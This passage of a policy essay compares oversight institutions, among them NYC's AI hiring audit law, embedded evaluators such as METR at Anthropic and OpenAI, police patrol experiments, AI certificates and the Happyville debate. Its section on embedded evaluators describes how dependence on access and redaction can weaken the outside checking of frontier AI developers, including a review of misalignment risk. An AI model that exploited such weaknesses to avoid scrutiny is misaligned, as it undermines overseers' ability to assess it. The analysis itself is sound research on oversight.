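If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

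*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators found 18 audits and 13 notices in a search covering 391 employers. The students could not tell whether this meant widespread disobedience, because the law covers a tool only if it carries enough weight in the employer's decision, and each employer judges that for itself. An employer that has posted nothing may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may not use such a tool at all. The researchers call this public uncertainty "null compliance".

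Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a published audit with a bad ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs much more. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

The audits that did appear were often poor. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours tracking down 116 audits by 11 auditors. About 83% were missing data on race or sex for at least some applicants. Some relied on randomly generated scores for applicants who did not exist. Because auditors may pool data from several employers, a company can publish an audit that contains little or nothing about its own hiring.

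The audits found possible problems, with 53% reporting at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit omitted how many applicants belonged to each group. Power described a similar pattern, except that here few employers produced even the paperwork.

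In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. City staff also had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

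The Comptroller's review checked the city's work, as the back-checks did with Gujarat's auditors, and it may have had some effect. The enforcing department agreed to most of the recommendations. By November 2026 it had more money and staff and a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. The law's first two years are therefore evidence about audits with hardly any enforcement. Stronger enforcement could produce more and better audits, but employers could still use a tool with a low ratio unless another law stopped them.

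### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two leading developers began letting outside evaluators work much more closely with them. These are voluntary arrangements with private organisations, but governments may copy them, and they raise the same problems of independence as Gujarat's audits.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

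The case for evaluators working inside a company is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model comes too late to catch harm during development, and can't establish whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model or how staff respond to a warning. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but AISI's accident in July supports the point about harm during development.

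Financial dependence is probably a smaller problem here than it was in Gujarat. METR seeks donations, which makes it less reliant on fees than a commercial audit firm, and Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But the need for access can create much the same pressure. METR can't do this work without the company's permission, and an evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it.

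Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. The Gujarat trial is somewhat encouraging, because the same audit firms became more honest once their incentives changed. But those auditors visited a plant for about a day, three times a year, whereas embedded evaluators may spend months sharing an office with the people they assess.

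Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators but gave them different freedom to investigate. METR's staff at Anthropic can follow a lead through internal systems much as an employee could, although Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. At OpenAI, each assessor works within a scope agreed with the company, so even an honest assessment can miss a danger outside that scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI's arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September.

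Anthropic's terms for publishing reviews have improved. When METR reviewed part of the company's August risk report, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't tell how many others, if any, a veto has blocked. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto the embedded team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication.

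Some redaction is sensible because publishing how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. How much it damages independence depends on whether the evaluator may tell readers that something important was removed. Every report should therefore include a statement like the one in METR's October review, even when that statement is less flattering.

Gujarat's reform also had outsiders repeat a fifth of the auditors' work without warning. A public institute such as AISI would be well suited to check embedded evaluators in the same way, by rerunning a random sample of their tests, because the companies neither select nor pay it. It would need access that the companies could not withdraw.

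## How visible oversight makes people feel safer

Unlike the Gujarat trial, police experiments in the 1970s measured people's fear as well as the harm. More recently, psychologists have tested whether a certificate makes people trust an AI system. Visible oversight surprisingly often fails to reassure people.

### From noticing to feeling safer

An institution can reassure people only if they notice it and infer that it is competent, honest and dealing with the problem. They may then lower their estimate of the risk, or keep the same estimate and worry less.

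A simple model of the change in the estimate is:

perceived risk afterwards = perceived risk before × (1 − c × r)

Here c is the person's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the body is competent and honest, and r is the share of the risk they think such a body would remove. Suppose someone in the invented country puts the yearly chance of an attack at 2% and then hears that the government has opened an institute. If they are 80% confident in the institute and think a good one would halve the risk, their estimate falls to 2% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 1.2%. This calculation doesn't include the institute's real effect. A minister's speech could raise c as much as good laboratory work, which the public can't see.

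Experience should correct misplaced confidence in a restaurant inspector fairly quickly, because diners notice food poisoning, but it works very slowly for a body that guards against rare disasters. In the invented country, 99 years in 100 would pass without an attack under an institute that halved the risk, and 98 in 100 under a useless one. After ten quiet years, a rational observer who started 80% confident in the institute would be only about 82% confident. Even an attack in the first year would lower that confidence only to 67%, because attacks can happen under good institutes too. Real people would probably react much more strongly to an attack, but until one happens they have little besides appearances to judge the institute by.

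People may judge AI by the institutions around it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and concluded that trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in the AI systems themselves. Only 12.4% of the studies were survey experiments, so much of this literature can't show whether trust in an institution causes trust in the technology.

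### Foot patrols in Newark

Police patrols are a good test of whether people's fear changes with their actual risk, because crime is common enough to count and researchers can ask residents how afraid they are.

In the 1970s, New Jersey paid for foot patrols in 28 of its cities. A foot patrol experiment ran in Newark from February 1978 to January 1979, according to *Neighborhood*, an entry in the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, a database of policing research. The researchers grouped eight beats into four matched pairs, and the police kept foot patrols in one beat of each pair and withdrew them from the other. The police also added foot patrols in four more beats.

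The Police Foundation's *Newark Foot Patrol Experiment* (1981) reports that adding foot patrols had no effect on the amount of crime people experienced. But residents noticed the officers, believed crime had fallen and felt safer. Residents of areas with added patrols also cut back on their own precautions more than people elsewhere did.

Merchants had the opposite reaction. They did not notice any increase in patrols, and they thought crime had got worse. The likely reason is that officers walked the beats mainly at night, when the shops were shut. This fits the idea that people have to notice a measure before it can reassure them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because police layoffs and unrest late in the experiment affected merchants more than residents.

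James Q. Wilson and George Kelling argued in their 1982 essay *Broken Windows* that the residents had reason to feel safer, because foot officers had made the streets more orderly by dealing with problems like drunkenness and begging. If residents feared disorder as well as crime, some of their reassurance was warranted. But the residents also believed that crime had fallen, and the figures did not support that.

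### Patrol cars in Kansas City

An earlier experiment in Kansas City, Missouri, varied how much police patrolled by car. Kelling, Pate and colleagues sorted 15 beats, home to about 148,000 people, into five groups of three with similar crime rates, incomes and populations (*The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment*, 1974). For a year from October 1972, one beat in each group kept its usual single patrol car, another had two to three times the usual patrol, and in the third, officers stopped routine patrols and entered only to answer calls.

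Kelling and colleagues surveyed about 1,200 households and 110 businesses and used police records. They found that the kind of patrol had no significant effect on burglary, robbery, car theft, vandalism or fear of crime. Residents also took much the same precautions under each kind of patrol.

Residents may not have noticed the change. Officers still drove into the beats without routine patrols to answer calls, and they spent some of their spare time driving around the edges. Helicopters and other special units operated as before. A car that passes in a few seconds is also much easier to miss than an officer who walks down the street every night.

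The Kansas City experiment did not prove that routine patrol has no effect on crime, though many people read it that way for decades. Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the original crime data in *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?* They compared only the beats with extra and normal patrols, because critics had argued that officers did not follow the rules properly in the beats without routine patrols. They also combined types of crime to make a modest effect easier to detect. The results were not clear-cut but pointed to a modest benefit from extra patrols, about half the size of the effect in studies that concentrated police on small, high-crime areas.

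If Weisburd and colleagues are right, the extra patrol cars in the Kansas City experiment prevented some crime without making residents feel safer. That may be the opposite of what some officers had suspected before the experiment, which was that patrol did more to make people feel secure than to prevent crime. This is tentative because the original study had only five beats of each kind, so it could also have missed a modest change in fear.

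### Security theater

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, coined the term "security theater" in *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that make people feel more secure without doing much to protect them. One of his examples is the National Guard troops who stood with unloaded guns in American airports after the September 2001 attacks. Passengers could see the soldiers but could not tell that the guns were empty.

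Schneier later defended some security theater in his essay *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007). One example was the electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborns to prevent abduction. Strangers had abducted about 233 babies in the United States over the previous 22 years, which he put at roughly one in every 375,000 births. Because abductions were so rare, the bracelets could not prevent much harm, but they were cheap and calmed parents. He made a similar case for the tamper-resistant packaging that drug companies introduced after someone poisoned bottles of Tylenol, a painkiller, in 1982. A poisoner with a syringe could get around the packaging, but people were more frightened than the danger justified, and the packaging brought their fear closer to the actual risk.

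The reassurance in these cases is largely unwarranted, even though it makes people's beliefs more accurate. Schneier's defence works only if people were too afraid to begin with. Hospital records can show this for baby abductions, but nobody has comparable records for catastrophes caused by AI, so an official who wants to calm the public can't cite a known rate to show that people are too worried.

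### Certificates for AI systems

Experiments on AI certificates come closest to testing the same mechanism for AI, and they disagree.

The most favourable results come from *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), which asked people to imagine applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides who gets an interview. Some participants saw a certification label and an explanation of what it meant, while others saw no label. In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised trust by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. In another, with 232 people, a simple label raised trust by 1.5 to 2 points, and one that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by about half a point more.

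These two samples were small, young and mostly German, recruited through social media and direct messages. The third experiment had 846 participants, in a sample meant to represent the British population, and the label still raised trust by about 0.8 to 1 point. The increase was about as large for a music recommender as for a system that screens applicants.

MyJob was fictional, so nobody had inspected it. Participants who saw a label were told that experts had checked the system, and most of them could only decide whether to believe it. A citizen who hears that a government institute has tested a new AI model is in a similar position.

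The British result may overstate how much certification reassures people, however, because De Almeida and colleagues told the comparison group that their system had not received a certificate. Part of the gap could reflect suspicion of the uncertified system. People who had seen a certified system also rated the competence of an uncertified one lower, so certifying one system can reduce trust in others.

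Other researchers have found a much smaller effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. For *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group had a robo-adviser, an AI system that invests money, and was told nothing more about its quality. Another learned that a reliable agency had certified its robo-adviser. A third had a formally verified robo-adviser, meaning that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would take account of their investment preferences. The last group had a certified human adviser.

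Neither the certificate nor the proof had much effect on trust. The median investment was higher with the verified adviser (€65,000 compared with €50,000), but Tausch and colleagues treat this only as a descriptive difference. Learning whether their investment had succeeded or failed changed participants' trust substantially.

One explanation for the disagreement is that a label helps only when people's initial trust is below a threshold, which Tausch and colleagues call the trust tipping point. Job-screening systems have a poor reputation, so trust in MyJob had room to rise. But the label helped the music recommender about as much, which doesn't fit this explanation well. The difference may instead come from what participants learned about the issuer. De Almeida and colleagues told people in the British experiment that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts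 checked the system against criteria from a European Commission group. Participants in the interview study *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also preferred the idea of labels from an unbiased third party.

Two of these findings matter particularly for AI safety. First, the quality of the evidence was only weakly linked to the trust it produced. A mathematical proof is much stronger evidence than a certificate, yet it hardly increased trust. In the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, people wanted verification more than any other kind of seal but understood it least. An institute that improves its science may therefore reassure the public no more than before. Second, success and failure had a large effect on trust. Investors eventually see how their investments perform, which can correct misplaced trust in a certificate, but the public gets no such regular feedback from a body that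 works to prevent rare catastrophes.

These experiments measured whether people would trust a particular product, and none tested a public safety institute. AISI and its American counterpart work on the risks of a whole technology, and someone might trust a certified chatbot but still fear what the next generation of models will do. To learn whether an institute reassures people, researchers would have to tell a random group about its work and compare their worry about AI with that of people who had not heard of it.

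People may also find a familiar person more reassuring than an institution. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026) surveyed 275 Australians and found that 88% would feel more comfortable with AI-written summaries of their medical appointments if their doctor reviewed them first. Respondents were predicting their own feelings, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But most patients can picture their doctor reading a summary, while few could describe what an AI evaluator does.

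### People who don't hear or don't trust

An institution can't reassure people who have never heard of it, as Newark's merchants show. The public can't see much of the testing of AI models, because AISI and its American counterpart keep it private. Even excellent testing may therefore reassure few people outside government and the AI companies.

People who do hear of a body may distrust the government behind it. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, tested this with 5,566 Democrats in the United States. They used an unusual case in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had defended the same policy under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The policy let farmers spray citrus trees with antibiotics to fight a disease, and the agency both times cited the same scientific evidence to argue that the risk to consumers was minimal.

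Everyone in the experiment read about the disease and the spraying. All but a control group then read the critics' warnings and the EPA's defence, with a photograph of one of the two presidents. Three days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, the researchers measured how much participants would pay for an $8 gift card they could spend only on orange juice.

| | Read the warnings and the EPA's defence | Wanted spraying to stay legal | Average value of the $8 gift card |
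|---|---|---|---|
| **EPA under Biden** | Yes | 28.6% | $1.61 |
| **EPA under Trump** | Yes | 21.1% | $1.69 |
| **Control group** | No | 46.9% | $1.64 |

Support for spraying and trust in the EPA's evaluation were both lower when the same evidence came from the agency under Trump rather than Biden, with support falling by about a quarter. Participants in the Trump condition also gave more of a $1 bonus to a group that campaigned against spraying, 39.4% compared with 34.3%. But the small differences in what participants would pay for orange juice were not significant. People can apparently lose trust in a regulator without changing what they buy, at least for a product as familiar as orange juice.

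The experiment included only Democrats, so it can't show whether Republicans would react the same way to an agency under Biden. If they would, any AI body with close ties to a president will struggle to reassure the whole country, even if its science is good. The American centre seems especially exposed to this problem now that its staff informally report to a White House office. News coverage may make it worse. Burnitt and colleagues analysed television transcripts and found that 37% of programmes mentioning an agency regulation also named the presidential administration within the same 15 seconds.

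General distrust of government probably matters as well as party loyalty. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 American survey and found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support AI regulation. This is a correlation, but it suggests that people who distrust the government may find little comfort in a new AI agency and may not want it to have more power.

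### When oversight is a sign of danger

The control group in the citrus experiment had the highest support for spraying, at 46.9%. The people who read the EPA's defence had also read warnings about spraying, and their support was lower even when the agency was under their own party's president. No group read the warnings without the defence, so the experiment can't show how much the defence helped.

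A new AI institute could have a similar effect. Someone who put the yearly chance of an attack at 2% might reason that governments don't set up institutes for trivial dangers, and raise the estimate to 4%. With the same confidence in the institute as before, they would then lower it to 4% × 0.6 = 2.4%. They would be more worried than they were at the start, even though they thought the institute was competent.

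Research in medicine also suggests that even a good result from a trusted expert may not comfort people for long. In *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease*, Alexandra Rolfe and Christopher Burton (2013) combined 14 randomised trials of 3,828 patients with symptoms, such as indigestion or back pain, that were unlikely to have a serious cause. Doctors often order a test in such cases partly to reassure the patient.

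The tests did little to reassure patients. Rolfe and Burton found no overall effect on their worry about illness or their general anxiety. Only three trials measured worry about illness, and their combined result was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. When the researchers excluded trials with outlying results, patients who had tests made somewhat fewer later visits to the doctor, so some may have felt relief that the questionnaires did not detect.

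A patient whose back still hurts has a daily reason to doubt a normal scan. People who worry about AI may have a similar reason to doubt an institute's announcement that a model has passed its tests, since they will keep reading about accidents and new abilities. The institute can also offer less reassurance than a doctor, whose tests can often rule out a particular disease.

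## When feeling safer does good and when it does harm

Reducing people's fear usually costs money that could instead protect them from a real danger. Economists have argued about this trade-off since the 1990s, often using the example of an imaginary town whose residents are afraid of their tap water.

### Happyville

Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, asked readers to imagine being the director of environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a natural substance, and every resident believes it may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate. Each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. But the ten best risk assessors in the world, including some who work for an anti-cancer campaign group, have found no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses. All ten would stake their reputations on its being harmless. The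 director has explained this skilfully and often, but the residents distrust all officials and are still frightened. Portney asked whether the yearly benefit of removing the substance would be $1 million, nothing or something in between.

Someone who answers $1 million can point out that economists normally measure a benefit by what people will pay for it, whether or not their reasons are good. If the residents wanted to spend their own $1 million on fireworks, nobody would ask an expert whether they would enjoy them. The residents' fear is also real suffering, and a treatment plant would relieve it.

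Someone who answers zero can reply that the plant would not prevent any cancer, while the money could save lives elsewhere. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compared 587 ways of saving lives. The median medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, and the median measure to control toxins cost $2.8 million. At the medical price, Happyville's $1 million would save about 53 years of life. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that about $7,000 spent on malaria nets averts the death of one child under five, so $1 million could save roughly 140 children. Whole societies face this choice too. According to NCPA, an American think tank, 185 life-saving measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life, but spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones could have saved 1.23 million years.

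Without the plant, the town's residents would probably keep their $1,000 each and go on worrying, rather than spend the money on hospitals or malaria nets as this comparison assumes. The objection is stronger when public money pays for reassurance. AISI is funded by taxpayers, and whatever it spends only on reassuring people can't fund work that reduces risk.

Portney also asked whether readers who valued the clean-up at $1 million would support damages of $1 million a year if a factory had put the substance in the water and someone had sued the owner. A reader could consistently say no, because residents' freedom to spend their own money on a groundless fear doesn't entitle them to someone else's money.

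The director could build a fake plant, with pumps but no filters, for a tenth of the price, and the residents would be just as calm and the water just as safe. But most people would object to the lie, and residents who discovered it would be even less likely to believe the director when the water really was dangerous. A purely symbolic AI institute likewise risks not being believed when it warns of a real danger.

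### Fear as a cost

The residents' $1,000 overstates the plant's reassurance value because they expect it to prevent cancers as well as end their worry, and it will only end their worry.

Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, proposed a way to count the relief alone. Economists who assess regulations already put a price on a day of headache or coughing, and Adler argued that they should do the same for fear. They would predict how many days of fear a rule would prevent, then multiply by a standard price based on surveys:

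value of relief = fear-days avoided × price of one fear-day

Suppose the plant would spare each of Happyville's 1,000 residents 50 days of fear a year, and the price of such a day, estimated from surveys, is $8. The relief would be worth 1,000 × 50 × $8 = $400,000 a year. The town should then build a plant that costs $300,000 a year but not one that costs $1 million.

Adler wanted public fear to count in policy decisions alongside deaths, injuries and the expense of complying with a rule, but not to decide them. The harder problem is putting a monetary value on fear. *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks* reports a survey about real contaminants, including a weedkiller and traces of prescription drugs. People said they would pay remarkably large amounts to reduce the risks, even when they weren't sure they were exposed. If surveys exaggerate the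 value of cleaner water, they may also exaggerate the value of calm. Counting fear also gives campaigners and companies a reason to stir it up, since a more frightened public would justify more spending.

In *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, Johansson-Stenman (2008) reached a compatible conclusion with a formal model in which people's well-being depends on both actual and perceived risk. Johansson-Stenman had argued in an earlier version that governments should promote people's welfare rather than simply do what they ask. But mental suffering is part of welfare. The model also allows a government to spend money on correcting people's beliefs. Information would be the obvious remedy in Happyville, but Portney ruled it out by assuming that residents believe nothing officials tell them.

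Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, found a reason to build the plant even if the residents' fear is not itself counted as a harm. They contrasted a populist director, who judges the residents' welfare by their own beliefs, with a paternalistic one, who relies on the experts. The populist might pay for the clean-up, as expected, but the paternalist might too, because fear changes people's behaviour. Suppose the tap water is safe, but each of the town's 1,000 residents spends $300 a year on bottled water. If a plant that costs $200,000 a year would persuade them all to go back to the tap, the town would save $300,000 on bottles and come out $100,000 ahead.

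People who fear too little also make harmful choices. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, found that in many situations the right adjustment to policy depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, regardless of the direction of the error. Judging the value of reassurance therefore requires knowing how frightened people are, what they do when frightened, and what they would do if they calmed down.

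### Bank runs

Reassurance is most valuable when fear causes the harm. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that a healthy bank can fail simply because its depositors expect it to. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explained the idea with a numerical example.

A hundred people deposit $1 each. The bank invests the $100 in loans that will be worth $200 if it waits, but only $100 if it has to cash them in early. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money early, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and shares whatever is left among those who wait. If *n* people withdraw early, each of the others gets:

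payment for waiting = 2 × (100 − 1.28*n*) ÷ (100 − *n*)

When only the 25 withdraw, the bank cashes in $32 of its loans, the remaining $68 grows to $136, and each of the 75 others gets $1.81, more than the $1.28 they would have got by withdrawing. But once more than about 56 people withdraw, waiting pays less than $1.28, so anyone who expects that many withdrawals should withdraw too, even if they don't need the money. If 79 people try to withdraw, the bank owes them $101.12 and has only $100. Depositors' expectations are therefore self-fulfilling, whether they expect calm or a panic.

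A government can prevent the panic by guaranteeing the deposits. A depositor who is sure to get paid has no reason to join the queue, whatever the others do. *The Explicit Costs of Government Deposit Insurance* describes an appealing conclusion that people often draw from the model, that the guarantee costs nothing because the government never has to honour it. The reassurance is warranted because it brings about the safety people believe in.

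The argument assumes that the bank's loans are sound. But Chicago Booth's *Bank runs aren’t madness* points out that insurance can encourage a bank to take excessive risks, because the bank knows that a risky investment won't start a run. So even here, calm depositors can make the bank more dangerous unless someone also inspects the loans.

### Drug approval

Reassurance can also do good by persuading people to use something that helps them. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makes this case for drug regulation. Patients often can't tell whether a medicine works even after taking it, because many people recover without treatment and others get worse despite good treatment. If buyers can't distinguish good drugs from useless ones, they may distrust them all. A regulator that reliably rejects bad drugs gives doctors and patients the confidence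 to use the rest. On this view, regulation helps create the market for medicines as well as restraining it.

The gain depends on whether the confidence is justified:

gain = extra users × (benefit per user − expected harm per user)

Suppose approval persuades 100,000 more people to take a drug that does each of them $1,000 worth of good. If one user in 1,000 suffers a side effect that costs $200,000, the expected harm is $200 each and the total gain is $80 million. If the regulator misses that the side effect actually strikes one user in 100, patients are just as reassured, but the expected harm is $2,000 each and approval causes a net loss of $100 million.

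This happened with the painkiller Vioxx. The FDA approved it in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it before its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because a trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

A regulator can also be too strict. Critics at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argue that the FDA gives more weight to avoiding harm than to achieving benefits, which delays drugs that could help patients. Refusing a drug protects the agency's reputation even when it leaves patients without a treatment they needed.

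### The lulling effect

People often take less care when they feel safer. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz give the examples of sharp knives, steep trails and icy roads, around which people act differently once they perceive the danger. If a regulator makes a product safer, its users may become careless enough to cancel the improvement.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi called this the lulling effect in a 1984 paper about child-resistant caps. The United States had required the caps on aspirin since 1972, but Viscusi found no fall in aspirin poisonings that could clearly be credited to them. Meanwhile, more children swallowed other painkillers that were not yet required to have the caps. He estimated that lulling caused about 3,500 extra poisonings a year among children under five, because parents who trusted the caps had become less careful about where they kept medicines in general.

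Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a child has a 10% chance of reaching the medicine shelf and a 50% chance of opening whichever bottle it picks up, so the chance of a poisoning is 5%. A cap on the aspirin cuts the chance of opening it to 20%, which lowers the risk from aspirin to 2%. If the parents then become careless and keep their medicines somewhere more convenient, and the child's chance of reaching them doubles to 20%, the risk from aspirin rises to 4%, still below the original 5%. But if the child picks up another painkiller that has an ordinary lid, the risk has doubled from 5% to 10%.

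Lulling may have mattered less than Viscusi thought. Sales of acetaminophen, the main rival to aspirin, were growing in the 1970s, so more children would probably have swallowed it even if their parents had stayed just as careful. Viscusi also found that a rising share of poisonings involved bottles left open. That may show misplaced confidence, but it may equally show that adults found the caps too frustrating to use.

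Studies of deaths are much more favourable to the caps. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency that enforces the rule, estimated in 2002 that the caps had reduced children's death rate from aspirin by about a third. In 1996, Rodgers had estimated a reduction of up to 45% for prescription drugs. The agency has an interest in these results. They don't strictly contradict Viscusi's, because a cap might slow a child down enough to prevent a fatal dose without preventing a poisoning. On balance the caps probably saved lives, even if they made some parents less careful.

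Viscusi argued in *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* that policymakers assume people are irrational when this justifies intervening, then forget people's limitations when a policy depends on them responding sensibly. Newark's residents took fewer precautions once they saw more foot patrols, a response that a police chief could easily have overlooked.

### Trust and the adoption of AI

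British politicians mostly talk about AI as if it were a medicine. Clark (2025), then a junior technology minister, told Parliament that a strong market in AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems, would increase trust in AI and drive growth. Kanishka Narayan later told a parliamentary committee that the UK would seize the opportunity of AI only if people adopted it with trust. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites estimates that AI could raise Britain's annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, worth up to £38 billion in additional output a year.

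The argument works for some uses of AI. If a hospital avoids a good diagnostic system because nobody can vouch for it, a credible check could benefit patients in the way Carpenter describes. The committee also acknowledged that public trust depends on Britain's ability to manage the risks, and wrote that "we are not there yet".

But the argument too quickly connects trust in AI products with the work of a safety institute. A hospital or an accountancy firm that hesitates to buy an AI system is probably worried about errors, leaks of confidential data and who will pay if something goes wrong. AISI's best-known tests look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If an accountant hears that the government has tested a model and concludes that the model's tax advice is reliable, the accountant has been reassured about a danger AISI did not examine, much as confidence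 in the aspirin cap may have spread to the bottle beside it.

The people who benefit from AI may not be the ones at risk either. Someone who never uses a chatbot could still die in an AI-assisted attack. With a drug, the person who takes it gets most of the benefit and most of the danger, and can choose not to take it.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, then researchers at the University of Oxford, raised a related objection in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, where they argue that the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and sets requirements for others, and its drafters treat a system that meets the requirements as one that people can trust. But deciding that a risk is acceptable means weighing one group's losses against another's gains. If a new benefits system is cheaper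 and faster than the old one, officials might reasonably accept it even though it wrongly rejects 2% of claims, but that gives a claimant who depends on the money no reason to trust it.

Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in institutions and in government uses of AI, and concluded that it was uncertain whether the EU could engineer public trust. People might distrust a system that deserves their trust or trust one that doesn't. A strict enough standard would reduce the danger of misplaced trust, but it wouldn't make people's trust depend on a system's quality.

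The bank-run comparison fits AI badly. Calming depositors makes a bank safer, but calming the public does not make a model any less able to help someone make a biological weapon. Calm might reduce the danger in one special case, where developers are skimping on safety tests because each fears that its rivals are doing so. Credible proof that everyone is testing properly could then let them all slow down. That reassurance would have to reach a few rival companies or governments, and the public's mood would hardly matter.

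The public's fear of AI also isn't much like Happyville's fear of its water, because the experts don't agree that AI is harmless. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains an exchange from 30 November in which Burnham, the prime minister, said the public needed confidence that AI could be a force for good. He also read out a letter from AISI, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

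Even in Happyville, a little expert doubt would change the answer. If the risk assessors thought there was a 5% chance that the substance killed two residents a year, the expected toll would be 0.1 deaths a year. At $12 million a death, preventing those deaths would be worth $1.2 million a year, more than the residents were offering to pay. Even a director who gave no weight to fear should then build the plant and equip it with filters.

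The most relevant danger for AI is that feeling safe lulls people into taking fewer precautions, though this will affect some people more than others. A company that gives an AI agent access to its payroll may not bother to limit what the agent can do if it believes a government institute has found the model safe. A ministry might delay planning its response to a cyberattack for the same reason. Ordinary people have few precautions to drop, since they can hardly protect themselves against an engineered disease. Their main defence is to demand stronger rules, and they may do less of that if they feel safe.

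## What voters ask for and what politicians gain

In surveys, people ask for much more than reassurance that someone is in control of AI. If reassurance were all they wanted, politicians could satisfy them with an institute that did nothing. It is less clear that voters reward politicians who provide more.

### Safety or innovation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In such an experiment, people choose between two packages whose features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice without asking people what matters to them.

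Each package was a made-up proposal for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, chose one from each pair, and rated both on a seven-point scale.

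People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps between government and company rules, and between international and national ones, were only about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. Excluding those pairs, people picked safety an estimated 60% of the time.

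The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, more modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. People with high incomes, university education and professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did, which may matter because politicians and their advisers mostly come from that group.

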